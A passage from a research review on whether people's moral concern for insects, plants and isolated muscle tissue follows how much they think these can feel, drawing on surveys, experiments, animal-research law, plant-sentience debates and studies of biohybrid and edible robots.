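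But the ratings do not suggest that people's concern for insects depends on the insects' intelligence. In a study by Myers and colleagues, students condemned harm to ants less than harm to pigeons, even though they rated ants slightly higher on agency. British respondents were slightly more willing to consider a caterpillar's pain than an ant's, although few people would say caterpillars are more intelligent.

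The best-known evidence that moral concern follows intelligence comes from a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander. He asked 50 of his Tumblr followers how many animals of each kind have the same moral value as one adult human. The median answers closely followed the number of neurons in each animal's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he had argued is a good guide to intelligence. For example, a human has about 53 times as many cortical neurons as a cow, and the median respondent thought 50 cows equal one human. If ordinary intuition matched neuron counts this well, it would suggest people track intelligence surprisingly accurately.

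A reader called Tibbar repeated the survey with 263 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and obtained much lower numbers. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, then ran a larger version with 526 Mechanical Turk workers. Respondents could write "no number" if they thought no quantity of an animal could equal a human. The table shows how many of each animal equal one human according to neuron counts and the median answer in each survey.

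| Animal | By neuron count | Alexander | Tibbar | Sleegers and Moss, with refusals | Sleegers and Moss, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 40 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 75 |

How refusals are counted largely explains why the earlier surveys disagree. If the researchers count "no number" as a very large number, the medians resemble Alexander's, and if they leave those answers out, the medians resemble Tibbar's. Leaving them out also changes the sample for each animal. Someone who thinks no number of lobsters equals a human drops out of the lobster figure but may stay in the chimpanzee figure, so the lobster median comes from the people who value lobsters most.

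The replication therefore reproduced the order of the animals but did not show that their values match their neuron counts. All the versions correlate highly with neuron counts, even though they give quite different values for a pig. The correlation was still high when Sleegers and Moss replaced the medians with ranks from 1 to 6. Any measure that puts these six animals in roughly the same order, including how much people think the animals feel, would fit about as well, so the correlation cannot show that intelligence is what people value.

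Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. A fifth thought one pig equals one human, while at least 30% required 112,000 pigs or more, or thought no number would be enough. Depending on the animal, 14% to 33% of respondents valued it equally with a human, and 18% to 32% thought no number could equal one. Few people gave an answer near the median. The medians may also be a poor guide to how people behave. A reader of the report remarked that the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime, the number that the median respondent valued as much as one person.

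The surveys provide almost no evidence about insects, because the only invertebrate they include is the lobster. Lobsters have no cortical neurons, and Sleegers and Moss believe that Alexander extrapolated the lobster's cortical neuron figure from its total neuron count.

### Species membership

People may care less about insects simply because insects belong to another species. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, review experiments on whether animals' mental capacities explain their lower moral status. In most of them, participants imagined that a virus threatens 100 individuals, and scientists can develop a vaccine only by infecting 10 healthy individuals of the same species, who will die. Participants rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). In a study of 918 people, the average rating was 2.85 for humans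 and between 4.33 and 4.85 for pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees and pigs.

To test whether intelligence explains the difference, the researchers told some of 103 participants about chimpanzees and others about humans with severe cognitive impairments that made them less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants still judged it much worse to sacrifice the humans (3.64) than the chimpanzees (6.72). The chimpanzee score is far above the range for animals in the larger study, so the gap may be unusually wide, but its direction is clear. Intelligence also doesn't easily explain why participants in the larger study protected squirrels slightly more than chimpanzees.

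The test for feeling compared puppies, described as extremely sensitive to pleasure and pain, with human patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the capacity to feel either. The 203 participants agreed that the puppies could suffer more, but judged it worse to sacrifice the patients (3.10) than the puppies (3.80). This is a clear counterexample to the view that concern depends only on present feeling, but species membership is less clearly the reason. The patients also have relatives and a past life, and many people have religious beliefs about human life. Kahane and Caviola accept that some other valuable property could explain the results, but think this unlikely.

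Participants objected more to sacrificing an animal the more they thought it could think and suffer, but this was not enough to explain the difference between animals and humans. In a study of 603 people, participants were somewhat reluctant to sacrifice even objects, which have no mind. They gave destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred a score of 5.83, where 7 would have meant no reservations at all.

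Kahane and Caviola also describe a study of 249 children aged 6 to 10 and 224 adults. Asked to choose between saving one person and saving a hundred dogs, 71% of the children chose the dogs, while 61% of the adults chose the person. The children and adults rated how much humans, dogs and pigs can think and feel similarly. A difference in perceived sentience is therefore unlikely to explain why adults prioritize humans so strongly, and they probably learn this priority as they grow up.

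None of this work included insects. A preference for humans cannot by itself explain why people mind hurting a dog more than a fly, since neither is human. Concern would also have to fade gradually as animals become less closely related to humans. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, cite research in which people felt more empathy and compassion for orangutans than for frogs, and found that perceived mind also falls as animals become more distantly related to humans. Their 41 student participants rated animals on scales for thinking and feeling, with a combined range of 0 to 200. Chimpanzees, dogs, cows, pigs and horses averaged 140, while tuna, dogfish, spiders and flies averaged 53. Because people attribute less mind to more distant relatives, a ranking of animals cannot easily show whether distance or lower perceived mind reduces concern.

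### Liking, disgust and diet

Comparing insects with one another avoids much of this difficulty, because a ladybird and a wasp are about equally distant from humans. In their second study, Hankins and colleagues recruited 73 omnivores and 73 vegetarians or vegans in the UK. Each participant rated the mind and moral standing of ten animals, and how much they liked each one. The list included five animals that people usually love (dog, rabbit, robin, ladybird and butterfly) and five that they usually loathe (skunk, rat, snake, wasp and spider).

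Participants gave more moral standing to animals they perceived as having more mind, but perceived mind did not fully explain why they favored loved animals over loathed ones. With perceived mind held constant, omnivores gave loved animals about 4.5 points more moral standing than loathed ones, on a scale from 4 to 28. In the same statistical model, an equal increase in moral standing would require about 10 more points of perceived mind, a third of the perceived-mind scale's range. Among vegetarians and vegans, this gap between loved and loathed animals was only 1.7 points.

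Both groups contain vertebrates and invertebrates, so having a backbone cannot explain the difference. Perceived thinking or feeling cannot fully explain the results either, since the rating of mind covered both. But a five-item questionnaire measures perceived mind imperfectly, so some of its effect may remain in the advantage of the loved animals. Liking is harder to separate from fear. Wasps sting, some snakes and spiders are venomous, and rats carry disease. An animal's harmfulness can lower its moral standing regardless of what people think it feels.

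The comparison between diets supports the idea that liking is part of the explanation. Vegetarians and vegans liked four of the five loathed animals significantly more than omnivores did, but the groups differed on only one of the loved animals, the robin. Vegetarians and vegans may give wasps and rats more moral standing partly because they do not loathe them. But the study did not randomly assign diets, and people who already care about animals are more likely to give up meat.

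Disgust could also reduce moral concern by reducing perceived sentience. Mikhalevich and Powell argue that disgust at unfamiliar creatures distorts both people's moral judgments of them and the mental states people attribute to them. If so, someone who finds maggots revolting may conclude that maggots feel nothing and so see no wrong in killing them. In a survey, moral concern would appear to follow perceived sentience, although disgust had reduced both.

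### The vertebrate line in law

Research law gives far more weight to a backbone than the public does. Mikhalevich and Powell report that the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, asks applicants about welfare only when they plan to use vertebrates, and encourages them to use invertebrates instead. The European Union's 2010 directive on research animals covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. The EU considered protecting decapods, such as crabs and lobsters, but decided against it.

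Mikhalevich and Powell also repeat a claim from a 2019 book that US agencies such as the Department of Agriculture class octopuses and all other invertebrates as "dissected tissue". The Animal Welfare Act, which the department enforces, contains no such class. It defines "animal" to include only warm-blooded animals, so it leaves out frogs and fish as well as octopuses and insects.

Some of these rules are changing. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters as sentient, but not insects. According to *Public Opinion and Animal Sentience*, a page by the animal rights group PETA, the NIH has asked scientists and the public to comment on guidelines for experiments on cephalopods. The request is not binding and does not cover insects. In August 2025 Perl and colleagues still described insect research as outside the ethical review that the law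 requires for other animals.

These legal lines are weak evidence of what ordinary people think. In 2021 the British public thought lobsters more likely than fish to feel pain, but the government's bill protected fish and left out lobsters. The Act that followed included lobsters because Birch and his colleagues had reviewed the scientific evidence, and there is no sign that public opinion had changed. The US Animal Welfare Act covers hamsters but excludes rats and mice bred for research, although they are also warm-blooded vertebrates. This doesn't show that Americans think mice feel less than hamsters. Cost, convenience and lobbying also affect which animals a law covers.

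The vertebrate line does not closely match the evidence on sentience either. DeGrazia knew of no evidence that frogs and other amphibians protect injured body parts, learn to avoid harm or make trade-offs, and thought it far from clear that they are sentient. Sharks appear to lack pain receptors and keep feeding while other sharks tear at them. European research law protects amphibians and sharks but not crickets, even though crickets tend a burnt antenna.

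Laws may also shape how people treat animals, which makes it even harder to infer people's judgements from the law. Perl and colleagues examined 1,359 papers on insects, published between 2003 and 2022 in fifteen journals. Of the papers that involved killing insects or handling them invasively, 84% reported no anaesthetic. The share of papers with a statement about the ethical treatment of the insects rose from 0% to 8%, mostly because of *Animal Behaviour*, the only one of the fifteen journals that requires such a statement for invertebrates. Entomologists who publish there may care no more about insects than their colleagues do.

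## Plants

Most British people think that flies feel pain, but fewer than half think that people should take that pain into consideration. With plants, people may instead feel concern without perceiving sentience. Most people in Western countries probably believe that trees feel nothing, and if so, any concern they have for trees must come from something other than perceived sentience.

### Where people place plants

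Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked Americans on Mechanical Turk to place 30 people, animals, plants and places in one of four regions, and analysed the answers of 117 of them. The inner circle (3 points) was for entities that deserve the highest moral concern and whose welfare the participant feels personally responsible for. The outer circle (2 points) was for entities that deserve moderate concern, and the fringes (1 point) were for those that deserve minimal concern and create no obligation. Everything else went outside the moral boundary (0 points). The 30 entities formed ten groups of three, so each group could score from 0 to 9.

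| Group | Members | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US president, soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | Gay person, mentally disabled person, refugee | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 |
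| "High-sentience" animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon National Park | 3.53 |
| "Low-sentience" animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood tree, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

The environmental group scored 0.89 points higher than chickens, fish and bees, although presumably few Americans think the Grand Canyon feels anything. This is a problem for the hypothesis that concern follows perceived sentience, which predicts the opposite order. The gap is more than four times its standard error, judging by the published standard deviations and correlations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

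The plant score is much less of a problem for the hypothesis. Plants scored below both groups of animals, as they should if moral concern follows perceived sentience. They did not score zero, but the hypothesis is about ranking, and some participants may have been unsure whether plants feel. It is harder to explain why plants scored only 0.12 points below the second group of animals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the British survey, about three quarters of respondents thought that fish and honey bees feel pain. If Americans think similarly, and moral concern depends only on perceived sentience, these animals should have scored well above a rose bush. Participants may have rated chickens and fish lower because they eat them, or plants higher because of the redwood, a famous and very old kind of tree, but the scores are averages for groups of three and cannot show which.

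There are two reasons to be careful about the environmental result. First, corals are animals and a reef is full of fish, so a participant who cares only about feeling could rank a reef above a single fish by adding up the animals in it. Second, the definitions of the circles mention personal responsibility, and people may feel that citizens are responsible for a national park in a way that nobody is responsible for a bee. The river in Ladak and colleagues' study is firmer evidence, because those participants did rate how much it could feel.

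The researchers chose the labels "high-sentience" and "low-sentience", and the 117 participants did not rate the entities' capacity to feel. In a later study, Crimston and colleagues asked 91 people how capable each of the 30 entities was of feeling fear and pain. People who attributed more fear and pain overall also had wider moral circles, with a correlation of 0.30, though this could partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings to everything. Because the figure averages over all 30 entities, it also doesn't show whether the people who include a redwood in their moral circle are the ones who think redwoods feel pain.

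The scale originally included an eleventh group, objects such as rocks. The researchers dropped it, partly because most participants struggled with the idea that an object could have moral standing. They kept the Grand Canyon, although it is mostly rock. People who place the Grand Canyon in a moral circle are probably thinking of its beauty, its age or its importance to the country.

### Harm to a plant and harm to what people value in it

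Cutting down a neighbour's apple tree wrongs the neighbour, and most people would object to it even if they thought the tree itself could not be wronged. Someone who objects to felling the last tree of a species may be objecting to the loss of the species, since the same person might not mind the felling of a common birch. Clearing a wooded hillside can upset people because it spoils a view. In all these cases a survey would record reluctance to harm a plant, although the person's concern is for something else.

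The clearest case of concern for the plant itself would be someone who hesitates to pull up a common weed in their own garden, even though it is not pretty and nobody will miss it. That person may be treating the weed as a moral patient.

Another possibility is that a thing is valuable in its own right but cannot be wronged. Many people would say it is bad to burn a Picasso painting, even if nobody would ever see it again, but few would say that burning it wrongs the painting. People may think of a very old tree in the same way. Wrongness ratings for plants are therefore hard to interpret, because the same rating could reflect concern for the owner, a belief that the world is worse without the plant, or a belief that the plant is a victim.

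### Forests, paintings and the last man on earth

Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, tried to separate some of these reasons. They distinguished indirect moral standing, which a thing has because it matters to someone else, from direct moral standing, which it has in its own right. They prepared eleven pairs of similar things, each matching something people tend to value for its own sake with something people tend to value for its use. The pairs included a forest about 200 years old and a new pine plantation, an original Picasso and a print of one, and a sea turtle and turtle meat.

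In the first study, 98 people rated how wrong it would be to destroy each thing in eleven pairs, from 1 to 7. Each pair matched something valued for its own sake with something useful. The things valued for their own sake averaged 5.79 and the useful ones 3.64, and the first kind was rated higher in every pair. The forest and the plantation are the most informative pair for plants. Both consist of living trees, so being alive cannot explain the difference, and there is no obvious reason to think that an old pine feels more than a young one. Participants may, however, have thought of the animals in an old forest. Across all the pairs, they expected destroying the things valued for their own sake to cause slightly more pain (2.73 against 1.77, also from 1 to 7).

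The researchers then looked at which of a participant's other ratings predicted the wrongness ratings for the eleven things valued for their own sake. The best predictor was how much the destruction would matter to other people, with a standardised coefficient of 0.57. Two participants who differed by one standard deviation on that rating but agreed on the others would tend to differ by 0.57 standard deviations in their wrongness ratings. The coefficient was 0.31 for the thing's value in its own right and 0.13 for pain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the objection to destroying forests and heirlooms therefore seems to be on behalf of the people who value them.

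The second study used a thought experiment from environmental ethics to remove anyone who might miss the things destroyed. In it, the last man on earth is about to leave for another planet and decides to destroy many of the things that remain. Another 102 participants rated how wrong it would be for him to destroy each of the 22 things. The average rating was 4.64 for things valued for their own sake and 3.06 for useful things. The gap was 1.58 points, compared with 2.15 in the first study, so most of it remained.

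However, the useful things still scored about two points above the bottom of the scale, even though they included a roll of banknotes, which is worthless on an empty planet. Some participants were probably judging the man for destroying things needlessly, whatever they were. The story also removes only the humans. An old forest would still have its birds and insects after he left, so the thought experiment cannot separate concern for trees from concern for the animals living there.

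A third study, with 109 participants, found that people were not just protecting things that are expensive or useful. Neither economic value nor usefulness predicted wrongness ratings once the researchers controlled for how much value participants thought a thing had in its own right. That rating did predict wrongness, with a coefficient of 0.41. But this link may be less informative than it seems, because someone who says that a forest has value in its own right has nearly said already that it would be wrong to destroy it.

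The fourth study is more useful here because it asked about particular qualities. In it, 108 people rated 60 things, including a rainforest, a rose, a weed, a dog and a computer. For each quality, the table shows how strongly a thing's average rating correlated with how wrong people thought it would be to destroy it.

| Quality | Correlation with wrongness |
|---|---|
| Beautiful | 0.69 |
| Sacred | 0.65 |
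| Old | 0.49 |
| Has a mind | 0.46 |
| Rare | 0.42 |
| Personal or sentimental | 0.17 |
| Economically valuable | 0.05 |
| Useful | −0.03 |

The study shows that people object to some kinds of destruction far more than to others, even among things that feel nothing, and that they tend to object more when the thing is considered beautiful or sacred. It does not show that people care more about beauty than about minds. Only about six of the 60 things are people or animals, and the rest are mostly objects, buildings and landscapes, so differences in mind could not explain much of the variation among them. A list with forty animals would probably give a much higher correlation for mind.

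In the final study, Bastian and colleagues varied how things were described. Each of 412 participants saw one picture, of an old forest, a cricket, a gemstone or a table. The text below it emphasised either the thing's usefulness and economic value or qualities such as beauty, rarity, age or mental capacity. Participants who read about those qualities rated destroying the thing as more wrong (an average of 5.69 on a seven-point scale, against 4.61) and thought the destroyer deserved more punishment (4.44 against 3.90). But they were not detectably more willing to spend their own time on a campaign to shame the culprit. These averages cover all four things, including the cricket, whose mental capacity the researchers could emphasise, so the effect for the forest alone may be larger or smaller.

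The researchers conclude that people can see beautiful, old or sacred things as having direct moral standing. Their evidence supports this fairly well if "direct" means only that people's objection to destroying a thing doesn't depend on anyone having a use for it. It does not show that people think a forest can be wronged, because nobody asked participants whom or what the destruction wrongs. Participants could have given the same answers while thinking of the forest as something like a Picasso painting.

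If a questionnaire compares plants with insects or AI systems and uses a redwood as the plant, the redwood's score will partly reflect its age and beauty, which a housefly and a chatbot lack. A common weed with no owner would be a fairer choice.

### Communities that treat plants as social beings

People who care about plants show moral concern without perceived sentience only if they believe that plants do not feel. In the dissertation *Who's at Stake?*, ojalehto (2017) writes that for the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, "trees feel pain, butterflies communicate, and the sun thinks about earth". The dissertation is based on years of work with a Ngöbe community of about 600 people on a forested island.

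In one experiment, 11 Ngöbe adults and 11 American university students ranked photographs of 16 things by their capacity for thought, communication, morality, hunger or desire. The photographs showed humans, animals, two familiar crops, natural things such as the sun and the ocean, a robot and a computer. The researchers expected the Ngöbe to rank plants and other natural things above the machines and the students to do the reverse. They also asked participants to explain some of their rankings, and repeated the work with larger samples. They concluded that the students judged whether something was an agent by looking for an inner mind that represents the world, while the Ngöbe looked at how it responds to and interacts with others.

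*Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García), the published version of these experiments, contrasts this conclusion with an older view, held by many researchers, that people everywhere share one concept of mind and that some cultures extend it to trees and rivers. If that is right, a Ngöbe farmer who says that a tree thinks means what an American would mean by it, and researchers can compare their ratings directly. But if the Ngöbe concept is about interaction, the same high rating expresses a different belief, and researchers using a standard questionnaire will misinterpret it.

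This difficulty has seldom come up in Western surveys because, as ojalehto points out, studies of how people perceive minds have rarely included plants and have more often asked about computers and robots. The six-country study recruited its participants online, so it probably reached few people who live as the Ngöbe do.

The Ngöbe findings do not contradict the hypothesis that concern follows perceived sentience, but they do not support it either, because the experiments measured beliefs about minds and agency, not reluctance to harm. The hypothesis would gain support if people who believe that trees feel pain were also more reluctant to hurt them. The community lives partly by growing crops among trees, so its members must cut and harvest plants whatever they think plants feel. They may also treat a tree with care because they have a relationship with it, as they would with a neighbour,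 and might do so even if they thought it felt very little.

Researchers might be able to test in a community like this whether people who attribute more feeling to a plant are more reluctant to harm it. That is hard to test on Americans, because if nearly everyone in a sample thinks trees feel nothing, there is almost no disagreement to study.

### Do plants feel anything?

A small group of scientists and philosophers think the usual Western view of plants may be wrong. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Plant sentience?*, argue that researchers should take the possibility of plant sentience seriously and test it. They favour plant neurobiology, which studies how plants use electrical signals to combine information and coordinate their parts, and compares these processes with animal nervous systems.

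*Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (Terrill and Veit, 2024) summarises the evidence on plant behaviour. A Venus flytrap may count the touches on its trigger hairs before it closes. The vine *Boquila trifoliolata* copies the leaves of the plant it climbs on, apparently to avoid being eaten. Tomato plants give off airborne sounds when they are cut or short of water. Plants also distinguish relatives from unrelated plants, adjust to past experience, and stop responding to some stimuli under anaesthetic.

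As with insects, the usual objection is that a plant could respond to damage without feeling it, much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without feeling anything. Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) say that researchers would have to find both plant behaviour that resembles the behaviour of sentient animals and something in plants that does the same job as the mechanisms behind that behaviour in animals. *Plants lack the functional neurotransmitters and signaling pathways required for sentience in animals* (Robinson, Blatt and colleagues, 2023) rejects the comparison with nervous systems on physiological grounds. The anaesthetic result is also weak evidence, since a drug that stops a plant from responding might only be interfering with its cells.

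Defenders of plant sentience say scientists apply a double standard by accepting behaviour as evidence of feeling in animals but not in plants. A cricket that grooms a burnt antenna is also just responding to damage, as a plant does. But the evidence for crickets includes their having a brain, which plants lack and which DeGrazia requires for a strong case. Terrill and Veit accept that there is currently no evidence that plants have a central system for integrating information. A defender can answer that a plant might feel in some way that needs no brain, but that possibility is not evidence that plants feel. Gutfreund argues that scientific methods cannot settle which organisms are sentient, a conclusion that would apply to crickets as well.

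Philosophers mostly side with the critics. In a 2020 survey that Terrill and Veit cite, about 7% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious.

Terrill and Veit, who do not claim to show that plants feel, think that many critics deny plant sentience partly because they assume it would put plants on a level with animals, which seems absurd to them. If so, these critics are inferring what plants can feel from how much plants matter, as meat-eaters seem to do with cows. Everyone has a motive to reason this way about plants, because everyone has to eat something. But Robinson and colleagues' objections are about physiology, and would stand even if the researchers' motives were suspect.

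Terrill and Veit reply that sentience and moral status both come in degrees. A plant might have feelings far fainter than any animal's, which they call quasi-sentience, and that would give it a small amount of moral status. Someone who had to choose between saving a quasi-sentient thing and a thing with no sentience should then save the quasi-sentient one. People could still think it much worse to kill a pig than a cabbage, and vegans could still eat cabbages. They leave aside views that base moral status on something other than sentience, such as agency.

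Terrill and Veit's reply rebuts one bad argument against plant sentience, but it does less to make plant sentience likely. Even if sentience comes in degrees among animals, plants may have none of it. Terrill and Veit also use "sentience" broadly, to mean any subjective experience. If a plant's experiences were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, it is unclear whether anything could go well or badly from the plant's point of view.

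Until there is better evidence, they recommend giving each plant so little weight that a few animals count for more than a great many plants, though they allow that an entire forest might outweigh one pig. The Americans in Crimston and colleagues' study also placed an old-growth forest, a reef and a national park above chickens, fish and bees, though probably few of them did so by adding up any faint feelings the trees might have.

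## Isolated muscle tissue

A strip of muscle in a laboratory dish is alive and twitches when someone applies an electric current, but it has no brain. Few people would admire it for its age or beauty, as they might a redwood. If people are reluctant to cut it, that is probably not because they think it suffers.

### Contraction, nociception and pain

A muscle cell contracts when an electrical signal spreads across its surface and releases calcium inside it. The calcium lets two kinds of protein filament slide past each other, which shortens the cell. In an arm or a leg the signal comes from a nerve, but electrodes can also trigger it, as Luigi Galvani found in the eighteenth century when he made the legs of dead frogs kick. Researchers can keep a muscle alive for a while after removing it from an animal by bathing it in a solution that supplies oxygen and nutrients. They can also grow new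 muscle from cells, and heart muscle cells can beat in a dish without any outside signal.

None of this requires the muscle to detect damage. *Ethics of biohybrid robotics and invertebrate research* (Xu, Lenczewska and colleagues, 2025) defines nociception as the body's response to stimuli that damage or could damage tissue. This response begins in nerve cells called nociceptors. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually goes with such damage.

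Contraction, nociception and pain can occur separately. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person's foot may pull away from a pin that the person cannot feel. Nociceptors detect the pin and the spinal cord makes the leg muscles contract, but no signal reaches the brain. Pain can also occur without the muscle, since many people who have lost an arm feel pain that seems to come from it.

Muscle in a living body contains the endings of nociceptors, which is why a torn muscle hurts. The main bodies of these nerve cells are next to the spinal cord, so removing the muscle cuts the endings off from them. Even if a severed ending still responded to a scalpel, its signal could not reach the spinal cord or brain. Muscle that researchers grow from muscle cells alone has no nerve endings.

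Xu and colleagues cite the view that pain requires a brain or a central nervous system. Neuroscientists disagree about which brains are enough. Some think fish feel pain, while others think only a mammal's cortex can produce it. Isolated muscle has no brain, so it could not feel pain on either view.

The moon jellyfish that Xu and colleagues study is a harder case than isolated muscle. Engineers attach a small electronic controller to a live jellyfish and use two electrodes to change how fast it swims. The jellyfish has no brain and no known nociceptors, but it has two nerve networks and secretes extra mucus under stress. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers monitor such responses and act cautiously in case the animal can suffer. Isolated muscle has no nerve network, so there is less reason to be cautious about cutting it.

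### Muscle as a control

Muscle could serve as a control for perceived feeling, meaning a comparison case that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. Muscle is alive, it moves, and it may come from a vertebrate such as a mouse, yet presumably almost nobody thinks it feels anything. The doubtful claim that US agencies class octopuses as "dissected tissue" sounds damning only because people assume it is impossible to wrong dissected tissue.

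People might hesitate to cut a twitching strip of muscle because it is alive, because it moves, or because it disgusts them. They should hesitate less over a dead strip if they care that it is alive, and less over a strip at rest if the movement troubles them. Disgust is harder to tell apart from concern, because someone who finds raw flesh revolting may also refuse to cut it. But that person would probably be just as unwilling to touch the strip to keep it alive, and might not mind if someone else destroyed it.

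People might also care where the tissue came from. They may feel that cutting up human muscle for no purpose disrespects the donor, or that it is wrong to waste a sample an animal died for. To test this, researchers could show all participants the same strip but tell some that it grew from a harmless biopsy and others that it came from a slaughtered animal.

Muscle tissue works as a control only if participants think it feels nothing. A twitch can look like flinching, so researchers would have to ask participants how much they think the tissue feels. They should also avoid tissue that contains nerve cells, which some laboratories grow together with muscle.

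No known study has asked people to rate isolated tissue alongside insects, plants and AI systems, though one may exist, so there is no basis for saying how people would rank muscle tissue relative to plants or AI systems. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns machines made partly of muscle.

### Biohybrid robots

*Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues, 2024) lists biohybrid robots that use living muscle to crawl, swim, grip and pump. Two such robots made in the same way may behave differently, because scientists cannot yet predict exactly how living cells will interact. Few researchers in the field have written about its ethics. In May 2023, Mestre and colleagues found 1,648 publications on biohybrid devices. Only 11 used a word such as "ethics" in the title, abstract or keywords, and five of those were relevant.

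Mestre and colleagues treat moral status as something that biohybrid robots might acquire in future, for example by becoming conscious, and do not claim that any present robot has it. They imagine a household robot that contains muscle and the junctions through which nerves control it. Its makers add more kinds of tissue every year, until people begin to wonder whether the robot feels pain.

They then consider several ethical theories, which give different reasons for treating this robot well. In virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, sparing a robot that might be sentient encourages kindness and compassion. For the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about responsibility towards nature, the robot would have value of its own because it is alive. It would not need to feel anything, so on his view a robot driven by a single strip of muscle would presumably have such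 value already.

In another of their scenarios, a swimming device powered by invertebrate muscle removes plastic from the sea and eventually breaks down. They discuss the danger to marine life and to the human food supply, but not whether breaking down is bad for the muscle. This omission fits the assumption that muscle alone is not a moral patient, though it shows only what a few researchers thought worth discussing.

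*Biohybrid Robotics and More-than-human Biopolitics*, by Astakhov and Mestre of the University of Southampton, draws on two years of interviews with experts and workshops with researchers and other interested parties. Astakhov and Mestre found that debates about what tissue-based robots are, and how people should treat them, "repeatedly collapse into the question of life". They consider this focus too narrow and argue for an ethics that comes in degrees and depends on context.

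The finding suggests that aliveness matters to people when they think about muscle, but it is weak evidence against the hypothesis that concern follows perceived sentience. If everyone in a workshop agrees that a strip of muscle feels nothing, they have no reason to argue about its feelings and will argue about whatever remains unclear, such as whether a robot made of living cells is alive if it cannot reproduce and needs a laboratory to survive. People may find that question interesting without being any more reluctant to throw the robot away. Astakhov and Mestre themselves describe most of these robots as disposable.

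The Southampton group also planned a conjoint survey of the public, using representative samples in the countries most active in this kind of research. According to the *Methods* page of the project's website, Biohybrid Futures, the researchers would randomly vary a robot's use, such as healthcare or companionship, and the moral problem it raises, such as environmental damage or the development of sentience. The project's publication list includes several works from 2026 but no results from this survey, and another part of the website describes the conjoint experiments in the future tense. Results would be only indirect evidence about moral concern, because the planned questions are about support for the technology and its regulation. Someone might want strict rules for sentient robots out of concern for the robots or out of fear of them.

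### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat is animal tissue, largely muscle, grown from cells for people to eat. Someone who avoids ordinary meat only because animals suffer has little reason to object to cultivated meat, so any remaining reluctance must have another cause. That cause may not be moral, since people also refuse food because it is expensive, unfamiliar or unpleasant to eat.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Meat-Summer Night's Dream*, explored reactions to a more extreme version of the idea. They invited six people from creative professions to a dinner set in an imaginary Paris restaurant in 2052. The supposed main course was a flying robot carrying meat grown from the stem cells of the ortolan, a songbird traditionally eaten in France. The researchers described the robot as having a computer for a brain and no consciousness. A feathered drone flew around the room, and then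 all but one guest, who had dietary restrictions, ate roast quail in place of the robot. The researchers interviewed all six afterwards.

One guest, a poet, said that if a biohybrid looks like an animal but has no feelings, harming it would be "ethically neutral". He then asked whether it would be wrong to grow a human body that feels nothing and eat it. By his own reasoning this would harm nobody, but he called the idea "powerful and gross", and the other guests were visibly uncomfortable. Someone can therefore believe that flesh feels nothing and that eating it harms nobody, yet still be repelled by the idea. A study that measured only reluctance would count this reaction as concern for the flesh.

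Another guest, a designer, doubted that growing beef in a laboratory would remove Hindu objections to eating it, because the cow is a religious symbol whether or not anyone kills one. Such objections would be based on the source of the tissue.

Movement affected the guests too. When the drone lost its way in the dim light and flew into a corner, one guest said it was trying to escape, and another said the accident made it seem to have free will. Its erratic flight was enough to suggest a mind, even though the drone contained no living tissue.

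Six people at a piece of theatre cannot show how common these reactions are, and Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to find out. They had also given each guest a topic to raise, and the poet's was philosophy.

### Edible robots made of gelatin

Two Japanese studies used robots that move but are not alive. For *Exploring the eating experience of a pneumatically-driven edible robot*, Nakata, Ban and colleagues (2024) made a soft stick out of gelatin, sugar and apple juice, with two air chambers. Pumping air into the chambers in turn made the stick swing from side to side, and filling both together made it stretch up and down.

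In the first experiment, 315 people each watched six short videos of the stick moving in different ways. They rated it higher on a combined measure of emotion, intelligence and seeming alive when it swung than when it stretched. Seeing more of a mind in the swinging stick did not put them off eating it, as they also rated it higher on a combined measure of how tasty it looked and how much they wanted to eat it.

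In the second experiment, 16 students at Osaka University ate one still stick and one moving stick, holding each in their mouths for ten seconds before biting it off. Typical words in their descriptions included "food" for the still stick and "creature" for the moving one. The students also gave the moving stick a higher score on a scale that combined intelligence, emotion, seeming alive, freshness and their own guilt about eating it. The average increase was large, about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the individual increases. But Nakata and colleagues did not test guilt separately, so the increase could have come mostly from the stick seeming alive.

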